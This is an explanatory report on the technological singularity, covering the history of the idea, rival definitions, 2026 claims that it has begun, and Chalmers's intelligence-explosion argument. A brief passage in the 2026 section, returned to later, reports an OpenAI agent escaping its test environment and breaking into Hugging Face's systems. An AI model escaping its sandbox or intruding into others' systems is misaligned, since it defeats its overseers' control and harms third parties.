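# The technological singularity in AI forecasting: definitions, scenarios for the world after it, and how they are assessed

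## Where the idea of a technological singularity came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history caused by technology. In most versions, the cause is a machine more intelligent than any person. Such a machine could take over scientific research, including research into better machines, and change would then happen faster than people could follow or steer. The term has no agreed definition. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings found in the literature, some of which do not involve AI.

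The phrase "post-AI singularity" is even looser and has no settled definition. It can mean a singularity caused by AI, which *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) more plainly calls an "AI-driven technological singularity". It can also mean the world after a singularity. *Postsingular Science* (2025) uses "postsingular" for a future science in which AI forms theories and runs its own research, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was already speculating about "the post-Singularity world" in *Technological Singularity* (1993). From here on, this report uses the phrase for the world after a singularity, whatever that turns out to be like.

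### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the word in this sense is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. His friend von Neumann, a mathematician who also worked on the theory of computing, had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gave no date for the conversation. The wording may be Ulam's own, because he did not put the sentence in quotation marks, although he used them just before it for von Neumann's remark on how the interests of humanity may change.

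That sentence does not mention machines more intelligent than people. Vinge thought it was about normal technical progress, which is the natural reading. But the evidence is a single secondhand sentence, and von Neumann spent part of his last years working on a theory of automata, so nobody can be sure what he meant.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed a mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, he argued, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, meaning one far faster than any before it. His guess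 for the date was 1978.

Three years later, Good (1965) gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would result. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good favoured building it, and the paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on doing so early. He declined to guess what principles the later, machine-designed machines would use.

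Vinge combined Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine with Ulam's word "singularity". According to a 2001 interview in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, by Vinge, lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his first in print on the subject. In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. As part of his evidence, he wrote that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible.

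In his 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge described several routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He called superhumanity the essence of the singularity, whichever route produced it, and thought that without it the world would get only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This view differed from von Neumann's, at least as Ulam reported it. Vinge also disagreed with Good about control, arguing that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

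The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a general readership. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a period, with no single triggering event, when technology changes so fast and with such deep effects that it permanently transforms human life. He derived this from a long trend he named the law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of technology helps to make the next, so information technology improves exponentially. He read exponential growth into Ulam's sentence, which he printed as a quotation from von Neumann. He also reprinted Good's passage, but ended it just before the proviso about control.

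Kurzweil also expected humans to merge with their machines, and thought the pace of events would look like a rupture only to people who had not merged. Vinge had also considered enhancing human intelligence. He thought it was probably the easier route, but was not convinced that it was clearly safer. Using one word for both prospects has caused trouble ever since. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) attributes "endless confusion" to the overlap between fears of superintelligent machines and hopes for enhanced human beings.

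### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 was not AGI, since it could not draft a letter. A system that could work as an accountant this year and, after some study, as a chemist the next would be a good candidate. Reaching AGI would not by itself be the singularity. In *AI singularity explained*, Harsh Shivam points out that writers usually treat AGI as a milestone that could come before it.

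A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Vinge distinguished two forms. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind equal to a human one but much faster. If it ran a million times faster, it would do more than a century of thinking in an hour. But speed has limits, since a dog's mind sped through a thousand years of a dog's life would probably never arrive at a human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would exceed human minds roughly as human minds exceed those of dogs, and Vinge thought it the better guide to the world after the singularity.

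In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. A mild form already exists. In *Import AI 477*, Jack Clark (2026), a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, reports that its researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, and that AI is contributing to its own development. People still direct that work. In the full version, an AI would improve its own algorithm, software or hardware without them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same distinction in a 2025 essay that Shivam quotes, calling the current stage a "larval version" of a system that updates its own code entirely by itself. If this process carried AI far past human ability in a short time, it would be Good's intelligence explosion.

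Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and forecasters describe it by how long it takes. A takeoff would be fast if superintelligence followed the first AGI within months, and slow if it took forty years, which would give governments, firms and schools time to adjust. Sandberg adds that a takeoff may be local, with one system or small group pulling ahead of everyone else, or global, with the whole economy growing together.

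### Growth, infinity and black holes

How fast this could happen depends on the kind of growth. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. Kurzweil illustrates the difference with the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many doubted that they could finish in fifteen years. With linear growth, the job would have taken ten thousand years. If their output had doubled every year, they would have finished in the fourteenth. But after ten years only about a tenth of the genome would have been done, so the doubters would have thought they were right for most of that time.

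Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while in faster-than-exponential growth the doubling time shrinks. Kurzweil thinks this happens in computing, where success attracts money and the money raises the rate of growth. Whether such growth becomes infinite in a finite time depends on how quickly the doubling time falls. If a quantity takes a year to double, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on, with the time halving at each step, all the doublings fit within two years, and the quantity passes every limit before then. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. If the doublings instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter, and so on, growth is still faster than exponential, but the times add up without limit, so the quantity is finite on any given date.

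In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving regularly. For example, one divided by a positive number grows without limit as that number shrinks towards zero, and division by zero is undefined. Ulam's "essential singularity" is a narrower technical term for a point near which a function varies so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. It is therefore a better picture of unpredictability than of growth. Ulam did not say whether von Neumann meant the technical sense.

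In physics, a black hole can form when a massive star collapses, and nothing, including light, can escape from within its boundary, the event horizon. Its centre is called the singularity, where density becomes infinite according to general relativity. The physicist Stephen Hawking, in a passage reproduced by the Long Now Foundation, wrote that the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future" would break down there. Vinge drew on this loss of foresight in 1983, when he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil likewise called the word a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend so radical a shift with their present intelligence, but he stressed that rates of change would stay finite.

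The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since used the event horizon as a metaphor to explain why people might not know exactly when they had entered the singularity. A traveller who falls into a black hole can cross the horizon without noticing anything, although there is no way back. Bostrom's remarks appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

### AI in December 2026

For most of its history the idea concerned machines that did not exist, but in 2026 several people who build AI, or whose business depends on it, began to apply the word to the present. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. Elon Musk said in January that the singularity had begun, and Altman agreed in July. In August the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered it on January 1. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, described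 the present only as "the foothills" of the singularity. Clark said at the International Monetary Fund in October that convincing evidence of its start had arrived that year.

Much of the evidence comes from science. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, which Kahn reports addressed more than 370 outstanding problems, including some of the most famous in the field. Clark adds that AI now outperforms the vast majority of software engineers, that researchers have used it to design viruses from scratch, and that drugs designed largely by AI are in trials. Control has also become a practical matter. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. According to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), OpenAI did not identify the agent as its own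 until days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. Change may be much slower outside the laboratories. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion would not transform daily life until firms had redesigned their work and governments had acquired expertise.

Many researchers reject the announcement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was asked whether the singularity had arrived and replied "No, and nor does Altman", since Altman's own forecasts put the necessary capabilities years away. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus judges the executives' claims by Good's standard, a machine far beyond any human, and complains that none of them has defined the term. Bostrom sees "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but notes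 that current systems lack continual learning. He compares working with one to having a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. Part of the disagreement is about which earlier idea of the singularity people mean. Clark quoted Vinge in his lecture, but he described AI speeding up science until people struggle to keep pace. That could happen without any machine that surpasses people at everything, and in this respect it is closer to the accelerating progress in Ulam's sentence than to the superhuman intelligence that Vinge insisted on.

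## Different meanings of the word singularity

Two people can agree on every fact about AI in 2026 and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun. One may be thinking of fast progress, and the other of a machine that outthinks everybody. In 2010 Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to clear up the confusion by listing the meanings he found in the literature, with some of the people who held them:

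- Accelerating change, the meaning used by Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart, is exponential or faster growth in technology, with the economy and society changing along with it.
- Self-improving technology, in the work of the computer scientist Gary Flake, means that better tools speed up the making of the next ones.
- An intelligence explosion, the feedback loop that Good described, is also the meaning used by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.
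- The emergence of superintelligence was the definition of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, which required only that technology create an intelligence above the human level.
- A prediction horizon, which Sandberg attributes to Vinge, is a point past which rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee with present knowledge.
- A phase transition, for the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the cyberneticists Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen, is a shift to a new form of organisation, such as many separate minds joining into a larger whole.
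- A complexity disaster, which the physicists Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West have studied, is a crisis in a system that has grown more productive and more interconnected but also less stable.
- An inflexion point, in the work of the physicist Theodore Modis, is the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down.
- Infinite progress means that some quantity becomes infinite at a definite date, and few people, if any, think this plausible.

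The physicist Frank Tipler comes closest to defending infinite progress. He proposed that a collapsing universe would contain infinite information at its final moment. Still, Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" leads some people to assume that every version of the idea involves an infinity, and therefore to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

He reduces the list to three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. These groups cover the most often quoted writers but leave out phase transitions, complexity disasters and inflexion points, none of which requires a machine that can think.

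### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Eden

Sandberg credits the three groups to Bostrom, who commented on Vinge's essay in 1998 and found three separate claims in it, which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality means that technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence means that people create a superhuman artificial mind. Unpredictability means that people today can know almost nothing about what happens after a certain date.

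Vinge seemed to believe all three claims. If progress became extremely fast and a superintelligence arrived, but people had foreseen the results quite well, we could say either that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had described it wrongly. Bostrom thought the choice was purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would not misunderstand each other. He doubted Unpredictability himself and regretted that some writers had made it part of the definition.

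Bostrom also considered what would happen if the technologies came separately. If engineers could build objects atom by atom but had no superintelligence, he expected very fast progress but no singularity, because people would still need years to design the complicated machines. He thought a singularity might still happen if they had a superintelligence but could not build things atom by atom.

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the field into three schools, which he called Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. These resemble Sandberg's groups, but Yudkowsky separated each school's modest core claim from its much bolder strong claim.

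The Accelerating Change school argues that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. Its strong version adds that change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The Event Horizon school argues that because human brains have produced all progress so far, minds above the human level will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong version holds that nobody can predict that future at all, just as you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. The Intelligence Explosion school argues that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong version holds that the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more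 than one further improvement of similar size.

Yudkowsky's main point is that the core claims support each other, but the three strong claims tend to conflict, so anyone who holds all three is probably contradicting themselves. For example, a forecaster who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, has to deny that superhuman minds would make the future unpredictable or push progress off the old curve.

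He also wanted a definition to come with an argument, and he rejected the inflexion point because nothing interesting seemed to follow from knowing when technology develops fastest. His account of the term's history is less convincing. He calls the Event Horizon the original meaning because Vinge coined the term, but this fits Vinge's 1983 article better than the 1993 essay, which put superhumanity first and in which Sandberg finds several meanings.

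Yudkowsky wanted to keep the meanings separate, but *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) combines them. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who had edited a book of essays on the subject, concluded that every careful account of a singularity by mid-century includes acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration can be in intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output or some other quantity. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, which may last a few hours or several decades. Superintelligence means minds so far above ours that an IQ score would be meaningless for them.

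This definition is demanding because it requires acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity together. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the first two, but he sees the arrival of superintelligence as one more step in a cosmic series that includes galaxies, living things and aeroplanes, and no more important than the earlier steps. Eden treats this as a powerful argument against the singularity, although someone who used the word to mean only superintelligence would count Chaisson as a supporter. Discontinuity is the weak part of the definition, because if a turning point can take decades, it is hard to distinguish from ordinary fast change.

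An earlier definition was much broader. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) described an event or phase that will radically change civilization, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the century. Eden later explained that they had left out superintelligence because they took it to be implied. But the definition does not imply it, because a virus designed with future biotechnology would also radically change civilization if it killed most of humanity.

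Eden also separates a singularity of artificial minds from one of enhanced human beings, and complained that people confuse the two. The distinction matters for definitions because a world of greatly enhanced people with ordinary computers would contain superintelligence, but no machine more intelligent than the people who use it.

### Weak and strong singularities

Definitions also differ in how intelligent machines must become. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in a finite time. The two can occur at different dates on the same growth curve. In the paper's illustration, AI starts at a hundredth of the human level, reaches that level after about ten years, and becomes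 infinitely intelligent about two years later.

Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition because the weak one depends on how you measure intelligence. A pocket calculator, for example, already exceeds people at arithmetic. He argues that a strong singularity would bring every other kind with it, because intelligence that goes to infinity passes every threshold anyone might choose. This is true of definitions that set a threshold for machine intelligence, but not of those that require an inflexion point, since growth to infinity never slows down, or a merger between people and machines, since the machines might advance without people.

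A bigger difficulty, which Kendiukhov accepts, is that physical limits prevent any machine from becoming infinitely intelligent. Taken literally, a strong singularity will therefore never happen. It is a feature of an equation, useful for marking roughly where the equation would stop applying and some other pattern of growth would begin. Kendiukhov thinks Good's passage about the ultraintelligent machine anticipates the strong definition, but Good said only that human intelligence would be left far behind, which doesn't require a machine to be infinitely intelligent.

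Public bodies have also started to use the term. *AI Singularity* (2025) is a white paper from the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental organisation concerned with the digital economy, though it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent official policy. It uses "technological singularity" for any accelerated technological progress with far-reaching effects on society, which would include the Industrial Revolution. It reserves "AI singularity" for AI that surpasses human intelligence and improves itself, which is the weak definition with self-improvement added.

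The paper then makes little use of its definition. It calls the AI singularity a "looming reality", but much of what follows is about AI that already exists. It discusses job losses, which it predicts will be worst in telecommunications, at around 65%, and it recommends retraining workers and forming partnerships between governments and companies. Some of this may be good advice, but it doesn't depend on machines ever surpassing humans.

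### Which meanings imply which

An intelligence explosion, which is a form of self-improving technology, implies superintelligence because it makes machines far more intelligent than people, but machines could also become superintelligent without one. In the simplest model that Sandberg describes, which comes from Yudkowsky, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If people are at 100 and machines start at 40 and gain three points a year, the machines match people after twenty years and then surpass them, with no acceleration. The change might still feel sudden, because people notice differences near their own level more than differences far below it. A machine that improved from the level of an insect to that of a mouse would attract less attention than one that improved from the level of a weak student to that of a brilliant one.

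Self-improving technology normally accelerates change, unless improvements get harder to find as fast as the tools for finding them get better. Change can also accelerate for other reasons, such as a growing population with more inventors. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, more people produce more technology, which feeds more people. The model's population becomes infinite at a finite date although nobody is cleverer than people are now, so even infinite progress does not imply superintelligence.

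An inflexion point and infinite progress are incompatible if they concern the same quantity. On the standard S-shaped curve, growth speeds up until the quantity is halfway to its ceiling, then slows down. Infinite progress requires that there be no ceiling.

The remaining meanings are more independent. Very fast change or superhuman minds might create a prediction horizon, but Bostrom's doubts show that a person can accept both and still reject the horizon. Phase transitions can happen without technology, as when single cells joined to form the first many-celled organisms. *Models of a Singularity* (Sandberg, 2011) describes a complexity disaster that does not require artificial minds. In its model of city growth, a city runs short of resources, an innovation gets it past the limit, and the next crisis arrives sooner.

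### Four test cases

Three hypothetical cases show the differences. In the first, a machine is far more intelligent than any person, but science and the economy advance at their old pace because experiments, construction and permits take as long as ever. In the second, economic output grows by 30% a year, perhaps because robots build factories that make more robots, but no mind exceeds the best human ones. At that rate, output would double in less than three years and be nearly fourteen times as large after ten. In the third, there are billions of copies of an AI that is only as capable as a competent person.

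The last case is the world of December 2026. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge, working with the company's AI model Claude, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. But Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out that no AI has yet developed a successor entirely by itself. Even the best systems are still uneven in what they can do.

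| Definition | Superintelligence without faster progress | 30% growth without a superhuman mind | Billions of human-level copies | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Yes, if the old pace was exponential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verticality | No | Yes | Probably | In parts of science only |
| Self-improving technology | No | Depends on the cause of the growth | Probably | Yes, with people directing it |
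| Intelligence explosion | No | No | No, but the copies might start one | No |
| Superintelligence | Yes | No | Only if the copies count as one mind | No |
| Weak singularity | Yes | No | Only if their abilities are added together | Depends on the measure |
| Prediction horizon | Yes for Vinge, doubtful for Bostrom | Possibly | Possibly | Disputed |
| Phase transition | Only if the machine changes how society is organised | Possibly | Probably | Too early to tell |
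| Infinite progress, or strong singularity | No | No | No | No |
| Eden's three ingredients | No | No | Only if the copies count as one mind and history breaks | No |

The table omits inflexion points and complexity disasters because their descriptions are not specific enough to classify them. Nobody can be sure of an inflexion point until growth has slowed.

Defining the singularity as accelerating change is too broad, because the definition applies to all four cases. Growth of 2% a year is also exponential, so taken literally, the definition implies that the singularity has been going on for as long as economies have grown steadily. The definition needs a threshold. Bostrom's Verticality adds one, although "extremely fast" is also imprecise. Defining the singularity as infinite progress is too narrow, because nothing meets that definition.

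The billions of copies are the hardest case to classify. Sandberg's review of growth models found that extremely rapid growth is likely if minds become cheap to copy, so the copies could affect the economy as much as a superintelligence would. It is less clear whether they would amount to one. A billion copies working together might do far more than any person, just as a large company can design an airliner that no single engineer could. But they might never have the idea that a better mind would have. Vinge's point about the speeded-up dog applies here too, since more dogs would not help much either.

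### Claims that the singularity has begun

On 23 February 2025, Musk posted on X, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’* reports that he uses the word to mean the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, which is the weak definition.

A year later, Musk based a similar claim on quite different evidence. Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to one another* that he called the network the beginning of the singularity. Agents do not surpass human intelligence by talking to one another. The remark makes more sense if he meant a phase transition, in which many agents form something larger than any one of them, but he would then have changed the definition.

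By November 2026, Elon Musk was again linking the singularity to intelligence. After the Riemann proof was announced, he wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," and welcomed his readers to the singularity, as Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reports. On the same day, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the proof as evidence that machines are becoming smarter than the best human experts. He was a little more cautious about the date, writing that superintelligence "is arriving". One proof cannot establish that AI surpasses human intelligence in every way, which is how Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defined superintelligence.

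Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that there is still no car that can drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot can come close to what an eight-year-old does without training. Other users objected that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's examples partly concern physical skills, and Good's definition covered only intellectual activities, so a superintelligence in Good's sense could be physically clumsy. But the examples suggest that AI still learns some things much less efficiently than people do, which counts against Musk if superintelligence has to cover nearly every field.

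Altman's position is harder to classify, but it seems closest to accelerating change. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." But he also wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, so he did not think it had arrived, and he called AI's self-improvement only "larval", so he was not claiming a full intelligence explosion. He expected profits from AI to pay for more data centres, and robots eventually to build more robots. He described progress as "one smooth curve" that would look vertical to people looking forward and flat to people looking back.

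He also forecast that systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. These forecasts are inconsistent with belief in a strict prediction horizon. The essay takes its opening image from the Event Horizon school, the word "takeoff" from the Intelligence Explosion school, and its argument from the Accelerating Change school. Yudkowsky had complained about such mixtures eighteen years earlier, calling them "Singularity paste".

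In July 2026, Altman went further and said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he again described an exponential curve with no single tipping point. This claim is hard to test because no date on an exponential curve is special, and someone in 2016 could have looked at the steep part ahead and said the same thing. To show that 2026 is different, Altman would need a threshold, such as a doubling time or a share of AI research that machines do without help.

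Hassabis seems to have meant something similar when he spoke of the foothills of the singularity at a Google conference in May 2026. He told Semafor, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he interprets the word as "the era that we're in". It is easy to claim that an era, or a period like Kurzweil's, has begun, because the claim is hard to disprove. But Hassabis gave reasons for thinking that this one was beginning. He said that AI agents and coding had started to work properly that year, and that parts of science and mathematics were speeding up.

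In July, Marcus tested the claims of Musk and Altman against several other definitions and found that the world met none of them. People have not merged with AI through brain implants, and he does not think the future has become impossible to foresee. By Good's standard, he counted at most two successes among ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should manage, though he counted before the autumn's results in mathematics. He also denied that technology has escaped human control, since people can still switch it off, and a person at OpenAI had launched the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But people have to know when to switch an AI off, and OpenAI took days to identify the agent as its own.

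Others have understood Altman to mean self-improvement. Fortune (2025) took his event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the singularity in much the same way. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman sets a stricter condition for crossing the event horizon: a system would have to keep improving itself without human intervention, much as living things reproduce without a scientist redesigning them.

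Klainerman does not think any existing system qualifies. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve looks for better algorithms, including some for training the language model it runs on. These are cases of AI improving AI, so Altman was right if the event horizon requires only that such improvement has begun, but Klainerman is right that AI has not crossed it if it requires a process that can continue without people.

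## The argument that machine intelligence will run away

The argument that AI will improve itself until it leaves people far behind is much older than today's systems. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. His better-known argument of 1965 has five steps:

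1. People will build a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine will be better than people at designing machines.
4. So it will be able to design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine will be able to do the same, and so will each of its successors.

The fourth step needs a further reason, because a machine could be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives one in *The Singularity*. People designed the first such machine, so it cannot be more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Because it is a better designer than people, it can make a machine more intelligent than any they can design, and therefore more intelligent than itself.

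Good's argument assumes that a better machine is possible. It also treats humanity as a single designer. Good compared his machine with individual people, but a company with thousands of employees would probably build it, and the machine might outdo each employee without outdoing all of them together. Running many copies of the machine might make up the difference.

### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

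Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where it went wrong. His version has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.

He counts an AI as superintelligent only if it is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. In his timetable, "before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

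The economist Robin Hanson objected that this conclusion was too weak to matter, because IQ scores were already rising by about three points a decade and culture was developing as well. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that three centuries at that rate would add 90 IQ points, which would be impressive but far smaller than the gap between a person and a mouse.

Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others involve motives, as when governments ban the research or a superhuman AI decides that a more intelligent successor is not in its interests. A natural ceiling on intelligence is not a defeater, because it would mean the ability did not exist. If Chalmers had counted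 everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, his argument would have shown only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it.

He thought that motives were the most likely defeaters. But reluctance to create better AI would have to be widespread, since one superhuman AI that badly wanted to do so might be enough if it came first. If it came later, other AIs might be able to restrain it.

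### Whether people can build human-level AI

Chalmers gives two main arguments that people can build machines with human-level intelligence. The first is that the brain is a physical system whose parts obey laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough that the simulation behaves like the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

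The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that no computer can reproduce human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that do not follow an algorithm. Chalmers replies that engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle argues that a simulated brain might have no mind. That may be true, but Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, and a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make a similar point with chess programs, which pursue a goal very effectively without needing to be conscious.

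The argument from evolution is weaker. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve only very rarely, and that anyone who wondered about it would still be living on a planet where it had. Our own existence therefore does not show that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers accepted enough of this to rest his case mainly on simulating brains, but he agreed with them that octopuses, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours, are some evidence that it is not so rare.

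Klainerman objects that human thought also depends on having a body. He argues that cameras and mechanical limbs do not give a machine hunger, pain or fear, which shape how people think. Chalmers had already answered critics who stressed embodiment and culture. He argued that if intelligence needs a body and a society, engineers can put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. Klainerman would not be satisfied, since he thinks even the robots that enthusiasts imagine fall far short of bodily experience. But his objection would rule out an intelligence explosion only if designing AI required hunger and fear. He gives no reason to think it does, and the AI systems that proved famous theorems in 2026 did so without ever experiencing hunger.

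Klainerman also doubts that brain processes fully explain the mind. If the mind had a non-physical part that affected behaviour and that nobody could copy, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers accepts this but sees little evidence that such a part exists.

Two of the best-known critics of the runaway argument do not contest this premise. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, although he thought people might have to painfully program much of it themselves. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence and disputes only the claims about what happens next.

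### Whether AI would pass the human level

Chalmers supports this step by arguing that people will probably create human-level AI by a method they can easily improve. Programmers can usually improve a program, and if a learning algorithm produced human-level AI, a better algorithm or more training should take it further. Not every method is so easy to improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to make it reliably produce geniuses, and simulating a brain more accurately only produces a more faithful copy of the same brain.

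One objection is that human intelligence might be the highest possible, or the highest that people can create. Chalmers cannot rule this out, but it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had only recently reached the limit. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be improved forever. Endless improvement is not necessary, because a small improvement is enough to get from human-level AI to something slightly better.

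The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers replied that greater intelligence does not require a more powerful class. If human brains are equivalent to ordinary computers, so are mouse brains, so the whole range from a mouse to Einstein fits inside one class, and there may be plenty of room in it above Einstein.

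Walsh objects on more practical grounds that the idea of a singularity confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at learning tasks. He considers this one of the strongest arguments against it. A system that learns to recognise speech improves at recognising speech, but its learning algorithm stays the same. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners. Walsh added in 2016 that human researchers had made every improvement to deep learning, the technique behind most of AI's recent advances, and that these improvements had been difficult to make.

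Walsh directs this objection at Chalmers's prediction that "we" will be able to improve the learning algorithm. At this stage, "we" means people, so the objection only partly applies. It matters more at the next stage, when machines have to do the improving. Its factual part is also out of date, because AlphaEvolve, one of the systems Klainerman discusses, has improved algorithms used to train its own language model. But Walsh's distinction is still important, because a system can become much better at many tasks without becoming any better at designing AI.

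Walsh also asks why the human level should be a tipping point. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and science has repeatedly shown that people are less special than they thought. Chalmers agrees that a runaway could in principle begin with a less intelligent system, provided it could improve itself. He starts with people because they are the clearest example of a system that might be able to create something more intelligent than itself. Walsh objects that this assumes the conclusion, since nobody knows whether people are intelligent enough to build the machine that starts the process.

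### From superhuman AI to superintelligence

A slightly superhuman AI would not transform the world by itself. Chalmers's argument that it would lead to superintelligence relies on his proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

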